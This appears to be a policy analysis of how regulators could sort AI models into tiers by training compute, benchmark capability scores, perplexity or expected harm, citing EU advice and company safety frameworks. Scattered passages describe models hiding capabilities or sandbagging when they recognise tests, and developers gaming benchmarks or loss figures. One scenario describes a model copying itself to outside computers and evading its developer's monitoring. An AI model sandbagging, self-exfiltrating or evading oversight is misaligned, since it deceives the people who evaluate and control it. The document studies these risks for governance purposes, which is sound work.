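By the median forecasts, about 48 new models would cross the EU's fixed line in 2028, but only about 15 new models would use at least a tenth of the largest model's training compute. If the line moved with the largest model, the regulator would have roughly the same amount of work every year.

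The forecasts have held up reasonably well so far. Kumar and Manning's method gave 23 models above 10^25 FLOP at the end of 2024, and Epoch counted 24. By April 2025 there were about 30, which fits the forecast of 32 to 64 by the end of that year. Epoch's database has too many gaps to test the forecast for 2026. The forecast of two models above 10^27 FLOP may have been slightly high. Epoch's largest estimate is still just below that line, but a 7 percent error could put one model above it.

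If other developers match Anthropic's efficiency, the number of very large models could grow more slowly than Kumar and Manning expected. Their count may also differ from a regulator's, because it includes models that never reach the European market and omits versions that other companies have modified. Like Kumar and Manning, Epoch AI projects growth, with more than 200 models above 10^26 FLOP by 2030.

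A moving line has a serious weakness, which is that one company's training run can shift it for everyone. If a company trained a model with 5 × 10^27 FLOP, a line at a tenth of the largest run would jump from 9.4 × 10^25 to 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Every new model between those figures would then fall outside the upper tier, even though the larger run did nothing to make it safer. The regulator would also need to know the size of the largest run, which companies often keep secret, and Erben and colleagues warn that developers could disclose figures strategically to move the threshold. They suggest tying the threshold to the general growth in compute among frontier models instead, so that one giant run would matter less.

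### The advice to the European Commission

Erben and colleagues recommend raising the EU's threshold to 10^26 FLOP to focus it on the 10 to 20 most advanced models. They think the current threshold covers too many models, including older ones that probably pose no systemic risk. The Commission should then review the threshold twice a year, considering how many models it covers, how much recent models have improved and how far efficiency has advanced. Training compute for leading models grows four- to fivefold a year, so it roughly doubles between reviews. A threshold that kept up would rise from 10^26 to 2 × 10^26 FLOP after six months and 4 × 10^26 after a year.

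They also suggest a moving line one order of magnitude below the largest known run, either as an alternative or in combination with reviews. By Epoch's estimate for GPT-6 Astra, that line would now be at 9.4 × 10^25, close to the fixed value of 10^26 they proposed. After another year of fourfold growth, the moving line would be nearly four times the fixed value.

The case for raising the line depends partly on a very uncertain forecast of how many models will exceed 10^25 FLOP. The study mentions aggressive projections of hundreds by 2026, but its own estimates for dates between August 2025 and August 2026 range from 25 to 2,007. Kumar and Manning's median of 77 by the end of 2026 suggests a heavy but much less alarming workload. Some of those models are old or no longer on sale, and need little attention.

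A threshold of 10^26 would also remove the presumption of systemic risk from most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026. To put any of them in the upper tier, the Commission would have to make the case for each model itself, which would take up some of the staff time that the higher threshold was meant to save. The study came out before Anthropic's disclosure and could not account for this. A better way to reduce the regulator's workload might be to keep the presumption at 10^25 and require less of the older and weaker models above it.

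### Whether more compute lines would help

The obvious way to refine a coarse upper tier is to split it into three tiers starting at 10^25, 10^26 and 10^27 FLOP. By Kumar and Manning's medians for the end of 2026, there would be 53 models in the lowest of these tiers, 22 in the middle and two at the top. Those numbers look manageable, but whether the tiers sort models by risk depends on how closely risk follows compute.

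Suppose that models are spread evenly across the compute scale, that risk rises steadily along it apart from some random scatter, and that the correlation between the two is *r*. If *k* tiers of equal width each carry duties that fit their average risk, they remove this share of the squared mismatch that a single tier would leave:

*r*² × (1 − 1/*k*²)

The second factor approaches 1 as lawmakers add tiers, so the share can never exceed *r*². With the correlation of 0.51 from the earlier illustration, two tiers remove 20 percent of the mismatch, four remove 25 percent, and no number of tiers can remove more than 26 percent. With a correlation of 0.9, two tiers remove 61 percent and four remove 76 percent. Finer compute tiers are therefore worth having if compute is a good proxy, but they add little if it is a poor one.

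Errors in counting compute also limit how close together the lines can be. Two counting methods that differ by a factor of 1.4 will put any model near a line in different tiers. If models are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, this affects about 15 percent of them when the lines are a factor of ten apart, and nearly half when the lines are a factor of two apart. Better training methods blur the tiers further, because new models reach the same capability with less compute and fall into lower tiers.

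Compute thresholds could also differ by field. Biden's executive order set a general threshold of 10^26 operations and a lower one of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. A lower threshold like this might catch a specialized model such as ESM3 that a general one would miss. But Heim and Koessler are unsure whether it makes sense, because specialized biological tools need about a hundredth of the compute of general-purpose models, so many laboratories could cross a low threshold, and because data quality matters more to what these tools can do. Cohere adds that a developer could avoid the lower threshold by limiting the share of biological data in its training set.

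Extra compute lines are easier to defend if they decide only how closely a regulator examines a model. Providers above 10^25 FLOP might only have to notify the regulator and send basic test results. Above 10^26, they might need independent testing before release, and above 10^27, they might have to discuss security and test plans with the regulator before training starts. If such a line is in the wrong place, some models will get too much or too little testing, which the regulator can correct once it has seen the results. Lines that decided who may use a model or which safeguards it needs would be much harder to justify, because two models with the same training compute can differ so much in what they can do.

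## Drawing tiers by measured capability

A regulator can test a model's abilities directly instead of inferring them from its training compute. It can combine many test results into a single score for general capability and set tier thresholds on that score, or it can set a separate threshold for each dangerous capability, such as giving real help with a biological weapon. A single score fits the EU's definition of its upper tier, which compares models with the most advanced ones overall. AI companies mostly use separate thresholds in their own safety frameworks.

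### A single score from several benchmarks

The AI Act doesn't specify how to measure high-impact capabilities. Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren (2025), in *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models*, offer a method in another of the studies for the Joint Research Centre. It relies on principal component analysis, a statistical technique that finds the combination of scores on which models differ most. Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, so this combination, the first principal component, can serve as a measure of general capability. The method has five steps:

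1. Choose benchmarks that are well known, varied, publicly available and not yet saturated. Each should cost less than about $1,000 to run and take a skilled person no more than three days.
2. Test a large number of models, from weak to strong, on all of them.
3. Rescale the results so that every benchmark has the same average and spread. Otherwise, the benchmark with the widest range of scores would dominate.
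4. Extract the first principal component, which gives each benchmark a weight.
5. Pick a reference model that is only just capable enough for the upper tier, and use its score as the threshold.

Hobbhahn and colleagues tried this on 33 models with four benchmarks. MMLU-Pro has multiple-choice questions on many subjects, and GPQA-diamond has science questions that can take an expert more than half an hour. MATH-level-5 consists of hard math problems, and HumanEval of short programming tasks. Let P, G, M and H be a model's results on MMLU-Pro, GPQA-diamond, MATH-level-5 and HumanEval, each written as a fraction between 0 and 1. The formula is then

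Score = 2.60P + 3.27G + 2.30M + 1.98H − 5.25

Subtracting 5.25 gives the average model in the table a score of zero. GPT-4o, the reference model, scored 0.99, so that was the threshold. Take an invented model that gets 0.70, 0.50, 0.55 and 0.90 on the four benchmarks. Its score is

1.82 + 1.635 + 1.265 + 1.782 − 5.25 = 1.25

and it belongs in the upper tier.

The weights look unequal mainly because results vary more on some benchmarks than on others. After rescaling, each benchmark contributes between 23 and 26 percent of the total, so a plain average would give much the same ranking. On a plain average, the invented model scores 66 percent and GPT-4o 64 percent. Hobbhahn and colleagues recommend a method close to the plain average for a regulator that wants the simplest reasonable option.

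The first component accounts for 69 percent of the variation in the models' results. Two further components account for most of the rest, and they capture differences that the single score leaves out, such as a model being unusually good at code for its general level.

The choice of reference model matters far more than the weights. Nine of the 33 models, including GPT-4o itself, reach GPT-4o's score of 0.99. If the regulator had chosen OpenAI's o1-preview, which scores 2.79, only two would have qualified. Hobbhahn and colleagues call GPT-4o an arbitrary choice and leave the decision to the authorities, but by July 2025 they considered o1 or Claude Sonnet 4 more realistic.

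### How stable the score is

To check the method, Hobbhahn and colleagues added random errors to the results and compared the new ranking with the old one. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and −1 when one reverses the other. Errors with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points gave a tau of 0.91. For 33 models, that means about 23 of the 528 pairs changed order. Dropping any one benchmark had a similar effect. They conclude that the method is robust enough for practical purposes.

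However, a stable ranking doesn't guarantee a stable classification. If each of the four results has an independent error of 2.5 percentage points, the total typically shifts by about 0.13. Mistral Large, at 0.94, and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B, at 1.11, were both closer to the threshold than that, so a rerun could easily have put either one in a different tier.

The table also contains obvious mistakes. It gives Llama 2 7B, a small, old model, 73.3 percent on MATH-level-5, slightly more than o1-preview. Hobbhahn and colleagues filled in a few missing results statistically, which may explain the figure. They describe the exercise as a proof of concept with many known failures, and a regulator would have to collect data much more carefully.

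### Testing in stages

Running every benchmark on every model would waste money, so Hobbhahn and colleagues propose testing in stages, with illustrative cut-offs. A developer first runs MMLU-Pro, which most developers do anyway. If the model scores below 65 percent, testing stops and the model stays out of the upper tier. Otherwise the developer runs GPQA-diamond and MATH-level-5, with cut-offs of 40 and 45 percent. If the model clears these, the developer runs the remaining tests, including reduced versions of SWE-bench Verified and MLE-bench, which measure how well an agent handles software and machine-learning tasks.

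The stages save the most work for small developers, whose models will usually fail the first one. But the stages and the formula can give different results. A model with 64 percent on MMLU-Pro, 60 on GPQA-diamond, 80 on MATH-level-5 and 90 on HumanEval would score 2.0, well above GPT-4o, yet fail the first stage. A regulator could fix this by setting the early cut-offs low enough to exclude only models that could not realistically reach the threshold.

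### Saturation and six-monthly updates

Hobbhahn and colleagues want the regulator to revise the benchmarks, the threshold and the testing instructions every six months. The threshold would rise as frontier models improve, so an old model could leave the upper tier without changing. That follows from the Act's reference to the most advanced models, but a model that could help a hacker before the update could still do so afterwards.

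Most of the benchmarks in the example soon needed replacing. In the original table, OpenAI's o3-mini already scored 95.2 percent on MATH-level-5 and 97.0 percent on HumanEval. Experts with PhDs score about 65 percent on GPQA-diamond. Mentat's *The benchmark ceiling* puts all frontier models between 91 and 95 percent on that test, with Claude Mythos Preview, a predecessor of Mythos 5.2, at 94.6 percent. Mythos Preview also scored 93.9 percent on SWE-bench Verified.

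MMLU-Pro is a harder successor to MMLU, which is nearly saturated. The newsletter Understanding AI estimates that about 6.5 percent of MMLU's questions contain errors, so no model can legitimately score much above 93 percent. GPT-4.1 reached 90.2 percent in 2025, and companies have since stopped reporting MMLU results. MMLU-Pro has better answer keys and ten options per question instead of four, but Hobbhahn and colleagues expected it to saturate before long too.

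As the benchmarks saturate, the leading models' scores converge. A perfect result on all four benchmarks gives a score of 4.90. If every frontier model gets between 91 and 95 percent on each, their scores can differ by at most 0.41. In the original table, the gap between GPT-4o and o3-mini was 2.1. The formula could still separate a frontier model from a weak one, but it could hardly separate the leading models from each other.

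Hobbhahn and colleagues count a benchmark as saturated when the three most capable models score within one percentage point of its ceiling. With the ceiling fixed at 100 percent, this rule would keep a benchmark in use even if faulty questions held every model's score to 95 percent. They therefore let the regulator lower the ceiling, which requires someone to work out how many questions are faulty.

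The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many more benchmarks, so it is less affected when any one of them saturates. Its scores also have margins of error. Epoch AI puts Gemini 3 Pro at 154, with a range from 151.5 to 158.4. If a law drew its line at 155, the index couldn't show with any confidence whether the model was above or below it. When the range includes the threshold, a regulator could ask for more tests, or apply the upper tier's duties until the developer shows that the model is below the threshold.

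### Testing whether a model is general-purpose

Both of the EU's tiers for models cover only general-purpose models, so a regulator also has to decide which models are general-purpose. *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation* (Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) proposes a test of generality to replace rough indications such as training compute above 10^23 FLOP. It rejects simple averages of benchmark results because benchmarks differ in difficulty, and a 10-point gain from 90 percent means more than the same gain from 30 percent.

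Their test covers four broad abilities, which they selected from a list of 14:

- attention and search;
- understanding and expressing ideas;
- learning and abstraction;
- quantitative and logical reasoning.

It rates individual questions by how much of each ability they demand. Finding one figure in a long table and doubling it, for example, takes a lot of attention but very little arithmetic. A language model assigns the ratings by following written rubrics, and human reviewers have checked the results. The collection has more than 16,000 rated questions.

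A model's level in an ability is the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time. To stop a weakness in one ability from distorting the measurement of another, the calculation leaves out questions that demand more of any other ability than the level being tested. For example, a model that reasons well but searches badly doesn't lose marks for reasoning just because the numbers it needed were hard to find.

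Burden and colleagues would like to tie these levels to human performance, so that one person in 1,000 could answer a question at level 3. This becomes impractical at higher levels, because confirming that one person in 100,000 can answer a question would require testing about 100,000 people. Burden and colleagues suggest extrapolating from easier questions or recruiting experts instead.

The next step is to combine the levels. An arithmetic mean lets a strong ability make up for a weak one. A geometric mean penalizes weaknesses more, and a harmonic mean penalizes them most. Burden and colleagues compared the three means on 15 models, six of which are shown in the table.

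| Model | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1 | 5.33 | 5.26 | 5.19 |
| OpenAI o1-mini | 4.44 | 4.42 | 4.40 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 4.13 | 4.11 | 4.09 |
| GPT-4o | 3.90 | 3.87 | 3.84 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.73 | 3.71 | 3.70 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2.30 | 2.28 | 2.26 |

The averaging rule makes almost no difference here. Under any of the three means, eight of the 15 models pass with a cut-off of 3.0 or 3.5, four pass at 4.0 and only o1 passes at 4.5. The rule would matter for a specialist model. A model with three abilities at level 6 and one at level 1 would have an arithmetic mean of 4.75 and a harmonic mean of 2.67.

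Burden and colleagues don't prescribe a cut-off, but they write that 4.0 seems to capture the models people intuitively consider general-purpose, and give GPT-4o as an example. Their table, however, puts GPT-4o at 3.90. A cut-off of 4.0 would exclude GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B from the general-purpose category but include a distilled model with 14 billion parameters, and GPT-4o's developer would have escaped the duties of both tiers.

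A regulator could instead set a minimum level for each ability. Requiring models to meet all four minimums would exclude strong models that are weak in one ability, so Burden and colleagues suggest three out of four as one option. For models close to the minimums, changing the required number by one can change the result. Either way, Burden and colleagues expect the regulator to recalibrate the test as models improve.

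### Separate lines for dangerous capabilities

A general score can't show whether a model would help someone make a weapon. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes a more direct test in which novices simulate the main steps of a biological attack, some with the help of a model and some without. If 10 percent of the unaided novices and 25 percent of the aided ones completed the steps, the model would have raised the success rate by 15 percentage points. Companies use results like this to judge whether a model has reached a threshold in their frameworks.

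The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracked three fields: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. Each had two levels. A model at the "High" level needed adequate safeguards before release, and one at the "Critical" level also needed them during development.

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework set Critical Capability Levels for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and automated AI research. It also included an exploratory approach to models that might undermine human control. When a model reached a level, the company was to tighten security against theft and review the case for the model's safety before releasing it.

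Anthropic's framework changed the most in 2026. The company had sorted models into AI Safety Levels since 2023, but in February it rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) around four capability thresholds. The new policy recommends that developers make a strong argument that their models are safe, rather than meet a fixed level of safeguards. The table summarizes the February version.

| Threshold | What Anthropic plans to do |
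|---|---|
| Significant help for people with basic technical training in making known types of chemical or biological weapon | Filters on what the model reads and writes, exemptions for trusted users, attempts to break the safeguards, security against theft |
| Significant help for groups such as expert-backed teams in making novel weapons that could do far more damage than COVID-19 | Protections at least as strong, for more kinds of use, and advice to policymakers on early detection |
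| Models with wide access and enough autonomy to carry out sabotage that could lead to a catastrophe | Regular reports on the models' abilities, behavior and monitoring |
| Models that could automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams | Logs of all critical AI development, ambitious security projects, systematic alignment tests, outside review |

The policy separates these plans from Anthropic's recommendations for the whole industry. For novel weapons, for example, Anthropic recommends protection that even well-funded attackers would be unlikely to defeat, but it won't commit to that level while competitors do less. A model that crosses one of these lines therefore triggers a weaker response than Anthropic considers necessary to keep the risk low.

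Anthropic has also changed its thresholds often, with three updates between April and May, according to its change log. One clarified that the threshold for AI research concerns a doubling in the pace of AI progress, not in researchers' productivity. Another revised the threshold for novel weapons to better match the threat. Anthropic lists version 3.4, in effect since July 8, as current. Frequent revision helps a company learn from its tests but makes it harder for outsiders to compare this year's verdict on a model with last year's.

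### Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2

Anthropic has two capability thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, a lower one for known types of weapon and a higher one for novel weapons. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5, a report on the model's abilities and safety, the company treated the model as having reached the lower threshold. In November it judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not reached the higher one. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with the November judgment in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), but doubted that this kind of testing would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability.

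Unlike EU law, Anthropic's framework distinguishes between the two thresholds, so Anthropic can reserve its most demanding precautions for a model that could help experts create something worse than any existing pathogen.

Yet Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2 probably fall between the same two thresholds, since Mythos is the more capable model and is unlikely to be below the lower one. The range between the thresholds is wide, from a model that can help a science graduate make a known weapon to one that falls just short of helping a well-funded team design a new weapon. So the complaint that tiers are too coarse applies to capability tiers as well as compute tiers.

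Capability thresholds are also useless unless the company applies the safeguards they trigger. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, reports that the filters were inactive for 11 months in contractors' chats with Anthropic's models. Anthropic disclosed the lapse in its August risk report and downgraded its February verdict. Contractors are a smaller group than the public and better known to the company, so the lapse may have added little danger, but better capability tests would not have revealed it.

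### Getting a model's best performance

Every test depends on elicitation, the effort testers make to bring out a model's best performance. In Hobbhahn and colleagues' table, DeepSeek-R1, one of the strongest reasoning models of early 2025, came third from last, with a score of −2.66, because it kept running out of tokens before it gave an answer. DeepSeek-V3, which DeepSeek used to build R1, came fifth. A regulator that relied on the table would have put the weaker model in the upper tier and left out the stronger one.

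Experienced developers also make such mistakes. In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed that it had run some of its dangerous-capability tests without basic techniques, such as asking the model to reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. It thought there was little risk that it had seriously underestimated its models, and it began to track such gaps.

Standard instructions would prevent many of these errors. Hobbhahn and colleagues specify details such as the number of runs and the settings for each benchmark, and they would give agents a fixed set of tools for running commands and editing files. They argue that the regulator doesn't need to measure each model's best possible performance, because it only has to compare models. That is reasonable for a general score, where every model is tested with the same imperfect method, but it doesn't work for a threshold for dangerous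 capabilities, because an attacker who puts more effort into a model than the testers did may get help that the testers didn't find.

Developers may also want a low score. Hobbhahn and colleagues consider two ways to get one: training the model to do badly on the benchmarks, or testing it carelessly. GPQA-diamond has 198 questions, and each right answer adds about 0.017 to the total, so a model 0.05 above a threshold would fall below it with only four more wrong answers. Avoiding the first stage of the test is even easier, since a model that would get 70 percent on MMLU-Pro can skip all further testing by scoring just over five points lower.

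Hobbhahn and colleagues reply that poor results would hurt a developer's reputation with its customers. They also propose banning training on the test questions and checking for violations through statistical tests, hidden questions and whistleblower reports. If the regulator got much better results using the developer's stated method, the regulator's figures would take precedence. These measures make cheating on general benchmarks risky. Reputation is a much weaker deterrent in tests of dangerous capabilities, because few customers would reject a model for being bad at virology, and some might prefer it.

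The model may also underperform. Some models can tell when they are being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and may behave differently as a result. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities. But it lists two limitations: the models may hide more than the company believes, and evaluation awareness may be more common than it believes. A regulator can't solve this just by standardizing the instructions, since a model that recognizes a standard test can recognize it every time.

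### Late and inconclusive tests

A developer gets the result of a capability test after paying for most of the training. By then a thief could steal the model, and the developer's own staff may be using it. Anthropic's early policy tried to deal with this by building in a margin for a sixfold increase in scale. If a model passed its tests with that margin, the company could keep training for a while without new tests. In 2024 Anthropic admitted that its techniques couldn't establish such a margin with confidence and that it had relied on rough predictions.

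It also lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six, because rushed testing had produced worse results. The longer interval is a drawback when models improve quickly, because a model could cross a line soon after one test and remain in use for months before the next. The rise in METR's time horizons between March 2025 and November 2026 implies growth by a factor of roughly 2.7 every six months, though METR changed its tasks during that period.

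Under the 2026 policy, Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months. The reports must cover internal models that pose significantly more risk than the company's public ones, including any it uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research. That reduces the delay for unreleased models.

When a model succeeds at a dangerous task, the tester knows that it has the capability, but a failure is inconclusive because it may only mean that nobody has found the right approach. Even if a model fails 100 independent attempts in a row, its true success rate could still be as high as 3 percent, at the 95 percent confidence level. At that rate, another 100 attempts would have a 95 percent chance of producing at least one success.

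Anthropic ran into this problem in February 2026 with Claude Opus 4.6. It concluded that the model hadn't reached its threshold for automated AI research, but found it increasingly difficult to rule this out with confidence. The judgment rested on assessments that were "more subjective than we would like". So the company published a report on the risk of sabotage, as it had promised to do for every future frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5.

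A law could work the same way and impose a duty once a developer can no longer show that its model is below the threshold. This would protect the public against weak tests and give developers a reason to build better ones. But a harmless model would face heavy duties if nobody had a good test for it, and more models would move up a tier as existing tests saturate. The approach is easier to justify for precautions such as reporting and monitoring than for a ban on release.

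Someone also has to decide when the evidence is good enough. Anthropic acknowledges that it can't yet specify in advance which tests will settle whether a model has crossed a threshold, and that companies may disagree widely about what makes a good risk assessment. It suggests that third parties should eventually judge these assessments, ideally under rules that are consistent across countries. Until then, two developers could test equally dangerous models and place them in different tiers.

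### Perplexity as a yardstick

In November 2026, OpenAI proposed a measure that avoids some of these problems because it needs no exam questions. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that most AI methods draw on an intelligence that comes from the simple process of training a model to predict a very large amount of text. He would therefore compare developers by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen. In Kaplan's summary, each company would adopt common limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and would stay below each limit until its ability to understand and monitor its models had reached a set milestone.

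OpenAI's leaders took up the general idea eight days later. In *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, Constantin (2026) reports that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called on AI companies to agree on limits and to put safeguards in place before each step up. These limits would work like tiers, each requiring new safeguards.

Perplexity has an advantage over compute because more efficient pretraining can lower a model's perplexity without changing the compute total. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a METR employee who considers perplexity much better than compute for this reason, though perhaps not ideal. A developer can also track it during pretraining, long before a model is ready for a test with novices.

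Comparing perplexity across companies is difficult, however, because their models divide text into tokens differently. Two models with the same total loss on a passage, say 1,000, predict it equally well. But if one divides the passage into 500 tokens and the other into 400 longer ones, their average losses are 2.0 and 2.5, and their perplexities are about 7.4 and 12.2. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead of tokens would fix this. Companies also train on different data, though, and a model predicts text more easily when it resembles its training data. Mowshowitz suggests that, at first, changes within one company's family of models matter more than comparisons between companies.

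Perplexity can miss much of the progress in AI models. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI's own figures show that perplexity hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, and most of the progress in that time came after pretraining. A perplexity limit just beyond GPT-4's level would have stopped only one of OpenAI's models from those years, the larger GPT-4.5. Pretraining began to improve again with GPT-5.3. OpenAI admits that it measured perplexity on only a small amount of unseen text, so part of the pattern could be an artifact.

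Kaplan replied for Anthropic on December 4. He welcomed the proposal, published Anthropic's own loss figures and agreed that loss helps forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. He also raised three objections, which the Chinese news report *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (凤凰网科技, 2026) sets out.

He argues first that loss doesn't measure what models learn from reinforcement learning. A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, although o3 is more capable.

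His next objection is that developers could game the measure with almost no downside, by changing their training in ways that make the loss look worse without weakening the model. Developers can also score badly on benchmarks on purpose, but that may put off customers, whereas few customers know or care about a model's pretraining loss.

Finally, he warns that a limit on pretraining alone would push companies toward more reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to give models goals their developers didn't intend. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement learning environments, the simulated tasks that models practice on, and has evidence that flawed environments contributed to some recent incidents. Lorica adds that Anthropic is also concerned that companies could use the time below a limit to find better training methods.

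Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* gives a rough idea of how much progress would continue under a limit. Ivanov compared reasoning models built on base models with the same perplexity. Their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose 52 percent as fast as those of the leading open-weight models, with a range of 35 to 75 percent. If the frontier gained 15 points a year, models held at a fixed perplexity would gain about eight. Ivanov isn't sure the result applies to closed models, especially if a limit gave companies a reason to put all their effort into other methods.

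Kaplan wants companies to track three other things alongside loss: how capable models are after all their training, how well they can evade monitoring, and how much they speed up AI research. These are closer to the dangers, but measuring them runs into the same problems of saturation, weak elicitation and models that hide what they can do. A regulator could still use perplexity during pretraining to decide which models to prepare to test, but not to determine which safeguards a finished model needs, because much of what makes the model useful or dangerous may come from later training.

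## Drawing tiers by expected harm

A capability test measures what a model can do, but the harm the model causes also depends on who can use it, what they intend, whether its safeguards hold and how well potential victims can defend themselves. A capability threshold is a level of skill, such as being able to guide a novice through making a known pathogen, while a risk threshold is a likelihood and severity of harm, such as a 1 percent yearly chance of an attack that kills more than 100 people. A regulator that uses risk thresholds sorts models by the harm it expects from them.

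### Two equally capable models

Suppose two models are equally good at helping criminals break into company networks. One developer publishes its model's weights, so anyone can download the model and remove its safeguards. The other sells access only to vetted customers and filters their requests.

Now add some invented numbers. Each year 200 criminals look for a model's help, and a successful attack costs its victims $20 million. An attempt succeeds 1 percent of the time without help and 5 percent with it, so help adds 4 percentage points. Of the 200 criminals, 90 percent get help from the open model. Only 20 percent get an account for the restricted one, and a tenth of those get past the filters, which leaves 2 percent. The extra harm to expect each year is

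Open weights: 200 × 0.9 × 0.04 × $20 million = $144 million

Restricted access: 200 × 0.02 × 0.04 × $20 million = $3.2 million

The open model's expected harm is 45 times as high, entirely because of access. If a regulator drew lines at $10 million and $100 million, it would put the open model in the top tier and the restricted one in the bottom tier. If it used a test of hacking skill instead, it would put both in the same tier.

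The totals can also change while the models stay the same:

| Situation | Open weights | Restricted access |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | $144 million | $3.2 million |
| Better defenses cut the benefit of help to 1 percentage point | $36 million | $0.8 million |
| Original defenses, with a 5 percent chance that thieves publish the restricted model at the start of the year | $144 million | $10.2 million |

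Better defenses move the open model down a tier, while the chance of theft moves the restricted model up one. Theft accounts for most of the restricted model's expected harm. The calculation leaves out benefits that would offset some of the harm. For example, companies could use the open model to find flaws in their own networks.

### Compute, capability and risk thresholds

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) argues that compute thresholds should serve only as a first filter, though Koessler had defended them with Heim. Capability thresholds should be the main trigger for further safeguards. Risk thresholds would be the ideal basis for these decisions because they refer to the harm itself, but estimates of AI risk are still too unreliable.

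Other industries do rely on numerical risk thresholds. In American aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. The British nuclear industry treats a yearly risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant, and as broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. Many industries use two thresholds like these to create three tiers. In the middle tier, companies must keep reducing the risk until further reductions would cost grossly more than they are worth.

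Koessler and colleagues mainly want AI regulators and companies to use risk thresholds to set capability thresholds. They would first choose an acceptable level of harm, then trace how a model could lead to it, and then work out how capable a model must be to exceed it. In the example above, suppose the acceptable level is $10 million a year. The open model reaches that level once its help adds about 0.3 percentage points to a criminal's chance of success. The restricted model, leaving theft aside, reaches it only at 12.5 points. The same risk threshold therefore produces a much stricter capability threshold for open release.

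A capability threshold set without estimating expected harm can be far too strict or too lax. Koessler and colleagues observed in 2024 that companies mostly asked whether a capability *could* cause large-scale harm and paid little attention to how likely this was. Risk thresholds would also let a regulator compare the risks from hacking and biology in the same units, such as expected deaths. A company that commits to a threshold in advance can't decide after testing a model that whatever risk it found is acceptable.

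Still, Koessler and colleagues would not base a decision on a risk estimate alone. There have been few incidents to learn from, and rare catastrophes are hard to estimate in any field. The relevant information is also split between companies, which know what their models can do and how customers use them, and governments, which hold the intelligence about terrorists and criminals. A company that wants to release a model also has a reason to underestimate its risk, and the uncertainty makes that bias hard to spot.

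Even with a perfect estimate, regulators would have to decide how much risk to accept. For an accident that kills 1,000 people, the yearly likelihood that regulators accept ranges from one in a million to one in 100 billion, depending on the industry and country. They would also have to decide which dangers each limit covers. American regulators once set a limit of 30 in a million for each of the three main dangers of a rocket launch: debris, toxic gas and blast. They later replaced these with one limit of 100 in a million for all three together. If an AI regulator kept adding separate limits for new dangers, it would allow more total risk each time.

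The regulator must also decide what to compare a model with. If each company counts only the risk its model adds to what competitors already offer, every company can call its contribution small. Koessler and colleagues warn that companies could then act recklessly, partly because they expect their competitors to do the same.

For now, they suggest that crossing a risk threshold could require a company to notify its board or regulator, or to run more tests, while capability thresholds remain the main basis for decisions.

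### The Oxford memo

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a research group at Oxford University, wants risk tiers to rely more on numbers. *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues), a memo it published in June 2025, is based on a meeting of experts from government, industry, academia and civil society. The memo defines tiers as categories of expected harm, each with safeguards that the developer commits to in advance.

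Caputo and colleagues illustrate this with four tiers, "acceptable", "risky", "dangerous" and "unacceptable". Each tier covers a range of combinations of likelihood and severity. For example, an 85 percent chance of a fairly insignificant harm and a 1 percent chance of a serious one might both be acceptable, but raising those chances to 95 and 5 percent might make both unacceptable. This is a risk matrix and has the weaknesses that Cox found, though Caputo and colleagues want every category to be based on numbers.

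They recommend numerical estimates wherever the evidence allows, and think cybersecurity is a good place to start. Security experts already know roughly how much damage cyberattacks do without AI, and existing reporting systems will pick up many new attacks. Models will also probably be able to break into weak systems before well-defended ones, so small incidents should give some warning of large ones.

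Numbers work less well for loss of control, where the possible outcomes vary enormously, or for damage to fundamental rights. For such harms, Caputo and colleagues would use a full scenario to define the top tier and partial versions of it to define lower ones. In the top tier, for example, a model might copy itself to outside computers and run there for months, while in a lower tier it might try but fail because its developer's monitoring catches it. A regulator can recognize these events when they happen, but it has to classify a model beforehand, so it must still judge how far the model could get.

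Capability tiers are the last resort, for risks where even scenarios don't work. This reverses the priorities of Koessler and colleagues, who rely on capability thresholds until risk estimates improve. The two approaches differ less in practice, because Caputo and colleagues expect capability tests to remain the main evidence for estimating risk. They would add evidence about attackers and defenses, some of which only governments can collect.

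### Safety margins

Because every estimate has some error, Caputo and colleagues would place a model in the higher tier if its estimate falls within a set margin below the line. The margin should be wider where measurement is poorer and in higher tiers, where a mistake would do more harm. A developer that wants a narrower margin in those higher tiers should face a heavier burden of proof.

Suppose the regulator in the earlier example uses a factor of two at the $10 million line and a factor of five at the $100 million line. A model would then enter the middle tier at an estimated $5 million and the top tier at $20 million. The open model, whose expected harm better defenses had lowered to $36 million, would stay in the top tier.

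These margins also shrink the middle tier. It was meant to cover a tenfold range of harm, from $10 million to $100 million, but now covers only a fourfold range. If the margin at the upper line grew to a factor of 20, the middle tier would disappear, because models would enter the top tier at $5 million, the same level at which they enter the middle one. A regulator with very uncertain estimates can therefore end up with two tiers in practice even if its rules define three.

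### Reclassifying a model

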